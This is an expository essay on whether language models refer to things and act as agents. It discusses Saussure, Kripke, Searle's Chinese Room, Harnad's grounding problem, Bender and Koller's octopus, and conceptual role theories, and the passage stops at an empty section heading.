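# Do language models refer to the world and act in it, or only manipulate symbols?

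## What is being asked, and what is a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and developers also connect the models to browsers and other software so the models can carry out whole tasks. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about how to describe what these systems do. Part of the disagreement is about reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out. The rest is about agency, or whether these systems act or people only talk as if they did.

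Suppose a language model produces the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not the earlier mathematician Giuseppe Peano. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two other ways the same string could appear. In one, ants wandering through the sand at a picnic happen to leave a pattern that looks like the sentence. In the other, Luke, a student taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. A passer-by can read the ants' pattern, but only Luke has said anything. What he said must be about Peano, because otherwise it could not be wrong about him. Is the model's sentence more like the ants' or more like Luke's?

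Suppose a user types "get me to Vienna by noon on Friday, as cheaply as you can" into a language agent, which is a language model run in a loop with memory, tools and a task. The agent searches a timetable, selects the 7.10 train, pays, and returns a booking number. Something has happened in the world, because there is a new reservation. But a ticket machine at the station also issues tickets when somebody presses the right buttons, and nobody thinks the machine decided anything. What would make the booking something the agent did for a reason, rather than something the user did with an elaborate tool?

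### Words, speakers and things

People use "meaning" for several different things, and the oldest distinction among them comes from linguistics. Ferdinand de Saussure's *Course in General Linguistics*, which his colleagues compiled from his early twentieth-century lectures, describes a sign as a concept joined to a "sound-image", the mental imprint of a sound. It rejects the idea that a language is a list of names for things. In Saussure's example, the Latin word *arbor*, the sound-image is the signifier and the concept "tree" is the signified. An actual oak outside the window is the referent, which is not part of the sign.

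The bond between signifier and signified is arbitrary, as Saussure showed with the ox, which is called *boeuf* on one side of a border and *Ochs* on the other. A concept is also distinct from its referent. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) adapts an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which "renate" (a creature with kidneys) and "cordate" (a creature with a heart) are true of exactly the same animals but mean different things. "Zeus" has some sort of meaning but no referent. So if a model learned something like the concept "tree" from the words that appear around "tree" in text, we would still have to ask whether anything in the model referred to trees.

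What a word refers to can also differ from what a speaker uses it to refer to. The standard example is Saul Kripke's, which Bianchi (2019) quotes and examines in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." In their language, "Jones" names Jones, not Smith, so Jones is the name's semantic referent. Yet the two people are in some sense talking about Smith. Kripke tentatively defined the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about and believes to meet the conditions for being the semantic referent. The distinction also applies to whole sentences. The lecture notes *Kripke on Donnellan* retell Kripke's example of a burglar who tells another that the cops are around the corner, meaning that it is time to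 leave, although the words themselves only describe where the police are.

The difference between a word referring and a speaker referring matters for language models. A model's word "Peano" might refer to Peano even if the model itself refers to nobody, much as a name on a printed page refers to someone although the page cannot think of anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer, and do not address whether the model itself counts as a speaker.

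Understanding a subject is different from referring to it. Luke may know almost nothing about Peano, and what he believes about him may be wrong, but his message is still about Peano. So a model's mistakes about a topic are weak evidence that its words lack reference, and its fluency is weak evidence that it understands. Consciousness, meaning that there is some experience in being the system, is also a separate matter. It bears on reference or action only if some argument makes it a requirement, such as the argument that nothing can intend to refer without being conscious. Such arguments exist, but they need defending, because the word "refer" does not itself imply consciousness.

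### Borrowed aboutness

Philosophers use the term "intentionality" for the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The term can be easily confused with intentions in the everyday sense of plans and purposes. Speaks points out that an intention is just one kind of mental state that has intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and fears.

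Maps, sentences and petrol gauges are also about things, but their aboutness seems to come from people. A blue line on a map stands for a river because people made and use the map that way. Such intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on an interpreter or user. Intentionality that does not depend on one is intrinsic (many writers say "original"). Most people assume that their own thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, since a thought about Paris does not seem to need an interpreter to be about Paris.

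Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the distinction with a machine that resembles today's chatbots: a computer that holds the contents of an encyclopedia and has the index turned into a question-answering system. Naive users might feel that they were communicating with another person. On the usual view they would be mistaken, because the system is still a tool and its answers are about things only as a by-product of people's use of it. A chess computer has something more like goals of its own, and some of its states represent the positions on the board, but on the usual view these goals and representations are derived too.

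Their most careful example is a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a physical state that its owners treat as meaning "quarter here". When a metal slug sets off the same state, they call it a mistake. If someone ships the machine to Panama, the quarter-balboa, which is struck from the same stock at American mints, will also set off that state. There the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and the American quarter counts as the slug. The machine's insides are the same, but what counts as getting things right has changed because the people around it want something different from it.

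Dennett and Haugeland describe the idea that no artefact could have more than derived intentionality as a persuasive theme that "is not really an argument". They think the most promising approach denies that even mental representations have a special, original kind of intentionality. If they are right, showing that a model's states have derived intentionality would not distinguish the model from people. Other philosophers keep the distinction but deny that intrinsic intentionality is a brute fact. Speaks lists several attempts to explain it in terms of causes, biological functions or lawful connections between internal states and the world. These attempts leave open whether a machine could have it, since nothing in the definition of "intrinsic" requires a brain. The machine would need states whose aboutness did not depend on what its users wanted, and the drinks machine plainly has none.

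### Two notions of an agent

Computer scientists use the word "agent" very freely. On the usual textbook definition, an agent perceives its environment through sensors and affects it through actuators. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of teaching slides, counts thermostats among the examples, along with humans and robots, and gives the idea a formula:

f : P* → A

Here P* is the set of possible histories of what the agent has perceived, A is the set of its possible actions, and f assigns an action to each history. A toy vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares is an agent in this sense: when it perceives that the left square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt, and when it perceives that the left square is clean, it moves right. A language agent also fits the formula. Its percepts are the user's request and whatever its tools return, and its actions are the messages and commands it produces.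 Language agents are therefore agents in the computer science sense, but this shows little, because a thermostat is one too.

Philosophers usually require more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes a standard conception, which explains action in terms of doing things intentionally, and a standard theory, which explains doing things intentionally as the effect of the agent's own mental states and events. The encyclopedia's entry on action calls causal theories possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. On such a theory, the agent booking the train would have to want the user to arrive in Vienna by noon, or at least aim at it, and believe that the 7.10 gets there in time. That aim and belief would also have to cause the booking.

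van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, put the contrast in terms of what is "up to" a system. An electric door interacts with its surroundings as surely as a person does, but nothing about the interaction is up to the door. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, though not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does remarkable things by itself, and still it is not up to the rover whether to explore. They object, however, to accounts that require intent backed by beliefs and desires, on the ground that these take human beings as the model and shut out most animals. They want a lower threshold (one that language models, in their judgment of 2024, did not yet reach). How low a threshold for minimal agency may sensibly go is a dispute of its own. For the moment it is enough that "agent" in a product description and "agent" in a philosophy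 journal can differ by the whole distance between a thermostat and a person.

### From predicting text to booking trains

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare name like "Peano" may become two or three tokens. The network then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. Each layer changes a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". These intermediate vectors are the model's internal states, where a researcher would have to look for anything like a belief or a concept.

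At the end the network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the network meets real text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its many numerical settings to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The expression after the minus sign is the sum, over the whole text, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A token given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for truth or for Peano. This is one reason people suspect that such a system only shuffles symbols, a worry philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

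The software generates text by drawing one token according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, then adding it to the text and running the network again. Because the draw is usually random, the same question can produce "Peano" one time and "Gödel" another, which complicates any claim that the model believes one or the other.

Developers usually train the base model further. In one common form of fine-tuning, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that this network scores highly. In reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, the model attempts an entire task, such as repairing a faulty program. An automatic check tests whether the repair works, and training raises the probability of the steps taken in successful attempts. This moves further from the original text,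 because training favors steps that led to success rather than tokens that match a document.

Many current models also take in images. Typically, an additional network divides a picture into patches and converts them into vectors that enter the model alongside the text vectors. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM" (large language model) both for text-only systems and for those that also process pictures, computer code and tool commands. An argument that assumes a model "has only ever seen text" therefore applies to only some models.

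The same textbook describes a language agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code wrapped around the model. The harness writes the prompts, keeps track of what has happened so far, calls external tools, and repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is finished, without a person steering each step. In the Vienna case, the model might first generate some text about what it needs to find out, then a search command in an agreed format. The harness detects the command, sends it to the railway's website, and puts the reply into the model's input. The model then generates another command, perhaps a seat selection, and the cycle continues until the payment goes through. The model still produces only tokens, but here they also bring outside replies into its input, such as the railway's list of trains, which doesn't happen when it merely completes a paragraph.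 Since the harness does the sending and fetching, one can fairly ask whether the candidate for agency is the model or the whole arrangement.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that, as of late 2026, write and run code, browse the web for information and interact with one another. They devote separate sections to assistants for shopping, flight operations, medicine and trading, and to automated scientific discovery.

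The fact that a language model is trained to predict tokens does not settle whether it refers or acts. Some people infer from it that the model does neither, which Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the "Re-description Fallacy". They observe that one could in principle write out an entire model as a single enormous mathematical function, but this would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a given situation. Explaining that requires knowing which internal parts cause what. Their point is sound, but it leaves the question open. A thermostat has internal causes too, and we cannot tell from the phrase "next-token prediction" whether the causes inside a model include anything that deserves to be called a belief or an aim.

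### Why the two questions are linked

Several well-known theories make it difficult to discuss reference before action, because they explain what words mean by what speakers intend. In the version that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, as Speaks describes it, what an expression means in a community depends on what speakers mean, or would mean, by using it. What a speaker means depends in turn on the beliefs she intends to produce in her audience by having them recognise that very intention. John Searle similarly grounds the derived intentionality of language in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*. Older descriptivist theories also give the speaker a role, since they hold that a name refers by way of some descriptive content the speaker associates with it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's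 entry on reference explains.

If Grice was right, a model with no intentions cannot mean anything by "Peano", and its sentence has at most the meaning people give it. Critics reply that people use language in silent thought, with no audience to influence, and that much normal conversation lacks such elaborate intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen consider a much weaker requirement, an implicit intention to use a word for whatever one's community uses it for. Young children seem to meet it, though they can't say anything sensible about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model meets it.

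Intentional action also depends on reference. On the causal theory of action, booking the 7.10 train intentionally requires the belief that it reaches Vienna by noon, which is a belief about a train and a city. A system with no states about trains or cities could trigger the payment, but it could not book the ticket for that reason.

Grice's theory explains reference by the speaker's intention, but an intention to refer to Peano is itself about Peano, so we still need to explain how a state inside the speaker can be about something. The causal theory of action also needs states of this general kind. On these theories, someone convinced that nothing inside a model is about the world would have grounds for denying both that it refers and that it acts. Finding states that are about the world would not be enough to show that it does both, because a state can represent a train without being an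 aim to do anything about it.

Not everyone accepts the link. Bianchi denies that the speaker's mind plays any role in fixing what a name refers to. He argues that Kripke's notion of speaker's reference cannot explain semantic reference, as Grice's followers want it to, because Kripke's definition already mentions the semantic referent. If Bianchi is right about names, "Peano" in a model's output might refer to Peano without the model intending anything, provided that the word's history connects it to him in the right way. On action, the *Agency* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency. An account that allows this might count the booking as the agent's own act without first establishing that the agent has a belief about Vienna.

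## Why think a system trained on text only manipulates symbols?

A base model is trained only on text, and text by itself is a string of marks. Many philosophers and linguists conclude that the model never connects the marks to trains, cities or Peano. Their best-known arguments come from different decades and have different conclusions. Some concern only meaning, and conclude that however well the system performs, its symbols are not about anything for the system itself. Others include a prediction that a system with only text will fail at certain tasks. People on both sides have conflated the claim about meaning with the prediction. Good performance can refute the prediction, but it cannot by itself refute the claim about meaning.

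### The man in the Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued against some researchers' claim that programs of the time literally understood the stories they answered questions about. One such program was given a story about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and it correctly answered that he did not eat the hamburger.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to which shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the sheets he returns answers, but he knows none of this. In time the rules become so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. As an argument:

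1. A person can carry out any program by following rules that mention only the shapes of symbols.
2. A person who carried out a perfect Chinese-answering program in this way would not thereby understand Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding Chinese that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle summarized the argument by saying that such symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that there are rules for arranging them but they aren't about anything. His conclusion is narrower than people often assume. He thought that machines could think, because he counted brains as machines, and that whether something made of other materials could think was an empirical question. Searle (1990), restating the argument in *Scientific American*, asked whether the program is "by itself constitutive of thinking".

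*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Searle aimed his argument at neural networks too, although a rulebook for matching shapes may sound more like an old-fashioned computer program. A man could look up a number for each Chinese character, do all of a language model's multiplications on paper, and convert the result back into characters, and he would still learn no Chinese.

The systems reply is an objection to the third premise. It holds that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese, and that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things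 too, since at some level of description a stomach processes information.

The computer scientist John McCarthy had an answer to the memorising move. Searle's man is Mr Hyde, wrote McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, and the process he runs in his head is Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". McCarthy is right about the logic. A man could memorise rules for a game of chess coded as numbers and win without knowing that he was playing chess, so what is true of the man need not be true of the process he carries out. However, this only blocks Searle's inference. It doesn't show that Jekyll understands anything, and most of the work is left to McCarthy's "other conditions". Müller (2025), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, takes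 the room to set a task, which is to explain how a system can understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. (Brains face a similar task, since presumably no single neuron understands Chinese.)

The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can interact with actual hamburgers as well as process the word "hamburger". Searle first observed that this concedes his point, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand any of the symbols.

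This second answer is weaker than it looks, because it again considers only what the man knows. Someone who thinks a symbol refers to hamburgers because hamburgers reliably cause it can say that it does so even if no component inside the robot is aware of the connection. Externalists, who hold that reference depends partly on history and community, would say something similar. Searle's intuition is strongest when "understanding" means conscious understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject his link between consciousness and intentionality might hold that a program can create understanding without consciousness.

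Searle granted from the start that the system could answer perfectly. His argument therefore doesn't predict that a language model will perform badly, and even an impressive transcript from one is not evidence against his argument.

### A dictionary that never leaves the page

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew on the Chinese Room but, unlike Searle, proposed a solution. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Suppose someone has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "zebra" gives the characters for "horse" and "stripes", the entry for "horse" gives more characters, and so on without end. This is very difficult but possible for an adult who already has a first language, and cryptologists have done comparable things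 by using their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help, a situation much like that of a base model, which developers train on a large body of text.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A purely symbolic system manipulates its symbols by their shapes, and each symbol connects only to further symbols.
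2. Connections among symbols do not settle what any of them is about.
3. So if the symbols mean something, an interpreter outside the system has supplied the meaning.
4. The meanings of our thoughts do not come from an outside interpreter, so thinking cannot be symbol manipulation alone.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Defenders of conceptual role theories, who explain a word's meaning by its place in a network of other words, reject or at least weaken that premise.

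Harnad's solution starts with the senses. When someone looks at a horse, it casts a shape on the retina, and the brain forms an internal copy of that shape, which Harnad calls an iconic representation. These copies are enough to tell two horses apart but not to recognise something as a horse, because there is no clear boundary between the copies produced by horses, mules and donkeys. Recognising a horse also requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever they might be confused with. The name "horse" attaches to this representation. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features from examples and corrections.

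After that, words can do a lot of the work. If "horse" and "stripes" have their connections to the senses, then "zebra" can inherit one through a definition:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

This definition would let a person who had never seen a zebra recognise one at first sight. So Harnad accepted that people can learn most words from other words, but he thought some words must get their meaning in another way.

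Harnad's argument does not strictly apply to language models, because he aimed it at systems that follow explicit rules for combining symbols. He counted it as an advantage of neural networks that they avoid the problem as long as they aren't meant to be symbol systems. But the networks in his 1990 proposal connect names to things because they receive sensory input. A text-only network receives token numbers, which are as arbitrary as the characters in the dictionary, so his worry still applies to it. Under his proposal, models that also take in images seem better able to connect names to things.

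Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem for modelling minds and not for AI in general, because if ungrounded symbols produced all the performance engineers wanted, they would have no reason to ask for more. But he also attributed the blunders of early programs to missing grounding. A program might answer questions about a scene sensibly, yet not "know" that a telephone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. Adding more symbols, he thought, would only connect symbols to other symbols, as a dictionary does. That expectation has held up badly, since developers added enormous numbers of symbols and performance improved a great deal. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, doubts that larger models alone can lead to general intelligence, but accepts that systems trained on large bodies of text match or approach human performance on many benchmarks. He denies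 that benchmark scores show whether a system's symbols are grounded.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller brought the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). It followed a long dispute on Twitter in 2018, which Michael, in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces back to a blog post. Bender and Koller distinguish form, the observable marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as a relation:

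M ⊆ E × I

On one account, meaning is a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers can use them to convey. A speaker can say "It's cold in here" to get someone to shut the window or to report the temperature. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it, which usually concerns something outside language, such as the window. Training text supplies the expressions without the intents, so, on this account, a system trained only on text cannot learn the relation between the two.

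In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could keep up everyday chat. They then imagine that A designs a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it went. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It might still satisfy A by praising the invention, as B used to do, but only because A would read meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that the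 octopus would fail here because it can't work out a useful answer to a new problem when the answer depends on what sticks and bears are like.

A chatbot in 2026 gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. This is some evidence against the prediction, but not a fair test of it, because the octopus listened to only two people, whereas a language model has processed a vast amount of text that includes plenty of advice about bears. Current chatbots have also been fine-tuned, and many take in images, while Bender and Koller's claim covered only systems trained on form. Still, they seem to have underestimated how much a large enough body of text can convey about sticks.

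One task the octopus really cannot do is find out what is happening on the island now. If A asks whether B's catapult is working, any answer the octopus sends back is made up. A model without tools is in the same position if a user asks whether the window behind them is open. Old text doesn't contain the answer, but a language agent connected to a sensor could look it up. This is a limit on the information a system has, and people face it too when they are asked about a place they can't observe.

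The argument about meaning needs more support, because someone might be able to learn intents from text that contains none. If one message asks someone to shut the window and the next reads "Done, it was freezing", the second is evidence of what the first was for. Critics made this point at the time. Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus would still only be connecting marks with marks, which brings the dispute back to Harnad's second premise.

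*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender and three co-authors, gave the charge its famous name in 2021. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) uses "stochastic parrots" to mean systems that recombine patterns from their training data without any understanding. The 2021 paper was largely about the risks and costs of ever larger models, and it relied on the earlier argument for its claims about meaning. Even so, its name for the charge has become much better known than the octopus example.

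### When text gives away its meaning

A cleaner version of the same question is whether a system could learn what programs do from source code alone, without running any. Bender and Koller doubted it, but noted that code often contains assertions, lines such as "assert x == 3" that programmers write to test their work. Since programmers usually write assertions they expect to hold, these lines provide information about what the code means. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much information they provide.

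They gave the learner more help than any real text would. It can consult an oracle that always answers correctly, but it can only ask whether two expressions e and e′ have the same value in a context κ. After finitely many questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program is always right, the learner has "emulated" the meaning of the language.

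Their first theorem covers what they call strongly transparent languages, such as simple arithmetic, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. The learner tries every possible string in a fixed order, shortest first, until the oracle marks one as equal to the expression. It stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "1+3". Two expressions have the same value exactly when the search stops at the same string for both, so emulation always succeeds.

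The second theorem covers a family of small Python-like languages, each with a fixed, hidden number M that may be infinite. Each program contains a number n and a function leq() that returns whether n < M. The learner has to represent "leq()" and "True" well enough for the second program to decide when they are equal.

Suppose M is infinite. Then leq() is true for every n, and the oracle always answers "same". The learner must stop asking at some point, say after trying values of n up to 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the oracle would have given the same answers, and the learner would have produced the same representations. Now let n be 2,000. The two expressions are equal if M is infinite and different if M is 1,001. But the second program has the same information in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Since the same argument works wherever the learner stops, no learner can emulate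 every language in the family.

This proof of impossibility depends on requiring the learner to make no errors over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a known ceiling, the learner can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They also state that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) later reported the same pattern in experiments. Models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language could consistently compare and evaluate them, but did substantially worse once the researchers removed the transparency.

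Neither theorem settles whether words refer. Even where the learner succeeds in getting from "2+2" to the string "4", the proof does not show that it can connect that string to the number four. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if an expression's meaning is the object it picks out in the world, an ungrounded system cannot, in a direct sense, understand it. They investigated whether the system could learn which expressions are equivalent.

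### Inside the quotation marks

Floridi and colleagues try to make the sceptical case precise with category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by drawing arrows between objects. Their diagram compares two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. Suppose Alice wants to know the main inputs for photosynthesis. On the human route she consults texts that people have written and interprets them:

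Alice's situation → human texts → claims about the world

On the other route she types a prompt, software turns it into tokens, a trained model produces a string, and she interprets the string:

Alice's situation → tokens → model and tokens → output string → claims about the world

They call the model's answer sound if an idealised person could draw every claim in it from reliable texts. In symbols, P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h), where h is Alice's situation. If the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water, then "light and carbon dioxide" is sound though incomplete. Adding "soil" makes the answer a hallucination. A refusal to answer is always sound, because it contains no claims.

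The argument about grounding needs one more arrow, for experience, which runs directly from a person's situation to the world. Its steps are these:

1. People who write "snow is white" have typically seen snow, or belong to a community whose members have.
2. The model's route contains no arrow for experience. Text goes in and text comes out, and the last step, reading the output as a claim, belongs to the user.
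3. Making a claim about the world requires disquotation, the move from mentioning the sentence "snow is white" to using it to say that snow is white.
4. A model cannot make this move, so it remains in a "quoted environment". It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", and never learns that Paris is the capital of France.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting text that people have already grounded.

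The mathematics contributes little to this conclusion. The model's route has no arrow for experience because they drew it without one, and it ends with the user's interpretation because they assigned that step to the user. A critic who thinks that a model can interpret its own output would draw a different diagram. They raise a version of this objection themselves and answer that the formalism makes the debate clearer and is easy to extend. That may well be true, but the case for the second and fourth steps then has to come from the surrounding prose. The human route in their comparison doesn't use the experience arrow either, since Alice gets her answer from books.

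Floridi and colleagues' prose sets a very high bar for grounding. It counts replies from tools as more content, so when a railway's website returns a timetable to a language agent, the agent has only received more text. It also counts camera images and robot sensor readings as representations. But human eyes also convert light into signals, which the brain then processes. To explain why people are still grounded, Floridi and colleagues appeal to experience and to social accountability, the fact that a person can be asked to justify what she says. Like some other arguments, theirs therefore makes consciousness a requirement for grounding. They cite research on how human concepts draw on the body, but such research can't show that grounding requires a body.

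They also allow that a model's outputs may be grounded, "but not by the LLM". Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that the word "Paris" in an output refers to Paris because it inherits its reference from the people who wrote the training text.

### Predictions and proofs

Searle's argument doesn't support the conclusion that AI won't discover anything new, since a room that returns perfect Chinese answers could also return a new theorem. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, complains that people who deny that AI can "really think" often draw that conclusion.

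If Bender and Koller are right that a system trained on form alone cannot learn communicative intents, such a system should do badly at working out what people think or want. Among the results Bakshi collects, Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 models did as well as people or better on most tasks in a broad set of tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. Also in 2024, Shapira and colleagues found that models did substantially worse when such tests were reworded to trip them up. Bakshi regards the evidence as unresolved as of early 2026. GPT-4 is an old model, and it had been fine-tuned, so its scores are weak evidence of what training on form alone can achieve.

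New mathematics would be a problem for Floridi and colleagues' account of hallucination. Suppose a model writes a correct proof of a theorem that appears in no existing text. If the human benchmark includes only what existing texts state, the theorem counts as a hallucination. They allow that a hallucination may happen to be true, but a theorem with a checked proof is not a lucky guess. If the benchmark instead includes everything an ideal reasoner could derive from existing texts, the theorem is not a hallucination, but the benchmark then extends beyond what people have already worked out.

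Even so, success in formal proof has no bearing on the claim about reference. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker has no access to what the symbols stand for. If someone replaced the word "prime" with "squiggle" everywhere in the proof and in the library of definitions behind it, the checker would still accept the result. Searle's man could in principle do the checking by hand without finding out that it had anything to do with numbers. Harnad noted in 1990 that symbol manipulation alone does not capture what mathematicians intend their symbols to mean.

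Finding a proof, unlike checking one, requires keeping track of many relations among mathematical ideas. Someone who thinks meaning consists of such relations will count a model's success at finding proofs as evidence that its words have meaning. A sceptic like Searle will not, because he granted from the start that the answers could be perfect.

Mathematics, however, is a hard case for sceptics who insist on sensory contact, because nobody has ever seen a prime number. Harnad could reply that a mathematician's word "prime" is grounded through a chain of definitions that begins with counting visible things, much as "zebra" is grounded through "horse" and "stripes". On that view, a text-only model lacks the beginning of the chain, whether it is adding two and two or proving a new theorem.

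## Can relations among words give them meaning without a link to things?

In his argument about the Chinese dictionary, Harnad assumed that connections among symbols cannot determine what any of them is about. An older tradition in linguistics holds that a word's meaning is its position among the other words in the language, so it doesn't depend on anything outside the language. On this view, someone who looks up "zebra", then "horse", then the words in that entry can reach the meanings without leaving the dictionary. Base models are very good at learning such positions, so the view would make it much easier for a text-only system to have meaning. It is less clear whether the system's words would also refer to things.

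### A word's place in the language

Saussure called a sign's position among other signs its value. French speakers use *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English speakers call the animal "sheep" and the meat "mutton". *Mouton* and "sheep" can refer to the same animal, but they have different values because only English has a separate word for the meat. Saussure also compared signs to trains. People call the 8.25 from Geneva to Paris the same train every day, although the engine, carriages and crew may all be different, because its place in the timetable makes it that train.

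The vectors that represent words in a language model partly resemble Saussure's values. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) explains that if someone trains word vectors twice on the same text, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, because training starts from random numbers. Its relations to the vectors for other words stay the same, so a vector taken alone carries no information about meaning. But Saussure's sign includes a concept, and text contains only written forms, so a structuralist has to hold that the relations among the forms are enough to recover the concepts.

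The literary scholar Leif Weatherby defends a structuralist reading in *Language Machines* (2025). Weatherby argues that language models produce language from the system of signs itself, without a mind behind it, and treats reference as one function of language, not as its foundation.

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) goes further and calls referential grounding a myth. He writes that if an expression represents anything, it represents its place among all other expressions. Following William Rapaport, he thinks that even a dictionary supplied with a real cat would not get the reader out of the circle of words, because the reader would connect the word "cat" with an internal representation of the cat, not the cat itself. He adds that "cat" is a general term that covers cats nobody has met, so no single act of pointing could give it meaning. In his view,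 pointing only helps people correlate their words with the world and with each other.

Havlík is right that one cat could not teach anyone the whole meaning of "cat". His point about internal representations is weaker. People see cats by means of retinal images, but it doesn't follow that they see only the images. Likewise, a thought could be about a cat by means of an internal representation. Havlík also says that pointing correlates words with the world, which concedes a good deal, since many defenders of grounding ask for just such a correlation.

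### Stamps, letters and payments

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) make a more moderate argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They begin with phrases that have meaning but refer to nothing, such as "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion". Even for words for ordinary objects, they think, referents matter less to meaning than one might expect. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass, or make them bigger than houses, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because a change in what counts as payment also changes how people can pay for stamps.

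According to conceptual role theory, the word "stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and ordinary text is full of evidence about those connections. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a learner can infer people's conceptual roles from text because those roles produced the text, much as an astronomer can infer gravity from the moon's movements. Whether a particular model has done so depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which nobody can infer from its training data or design. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

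This is a convincing account of one part of meaning. It explains how people can reason about a king of San Francisco who doesn't exist. But Piantadosi and Hill also say that having the right relationships "allows you to determine the reference". That is true for someone who already knows which things are letters and which events are payments, because she can use this knowledge to identify the stamps. Determining reference is harder for a text-only model, because none of its words is already linked to anything.

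### Three people and their heights

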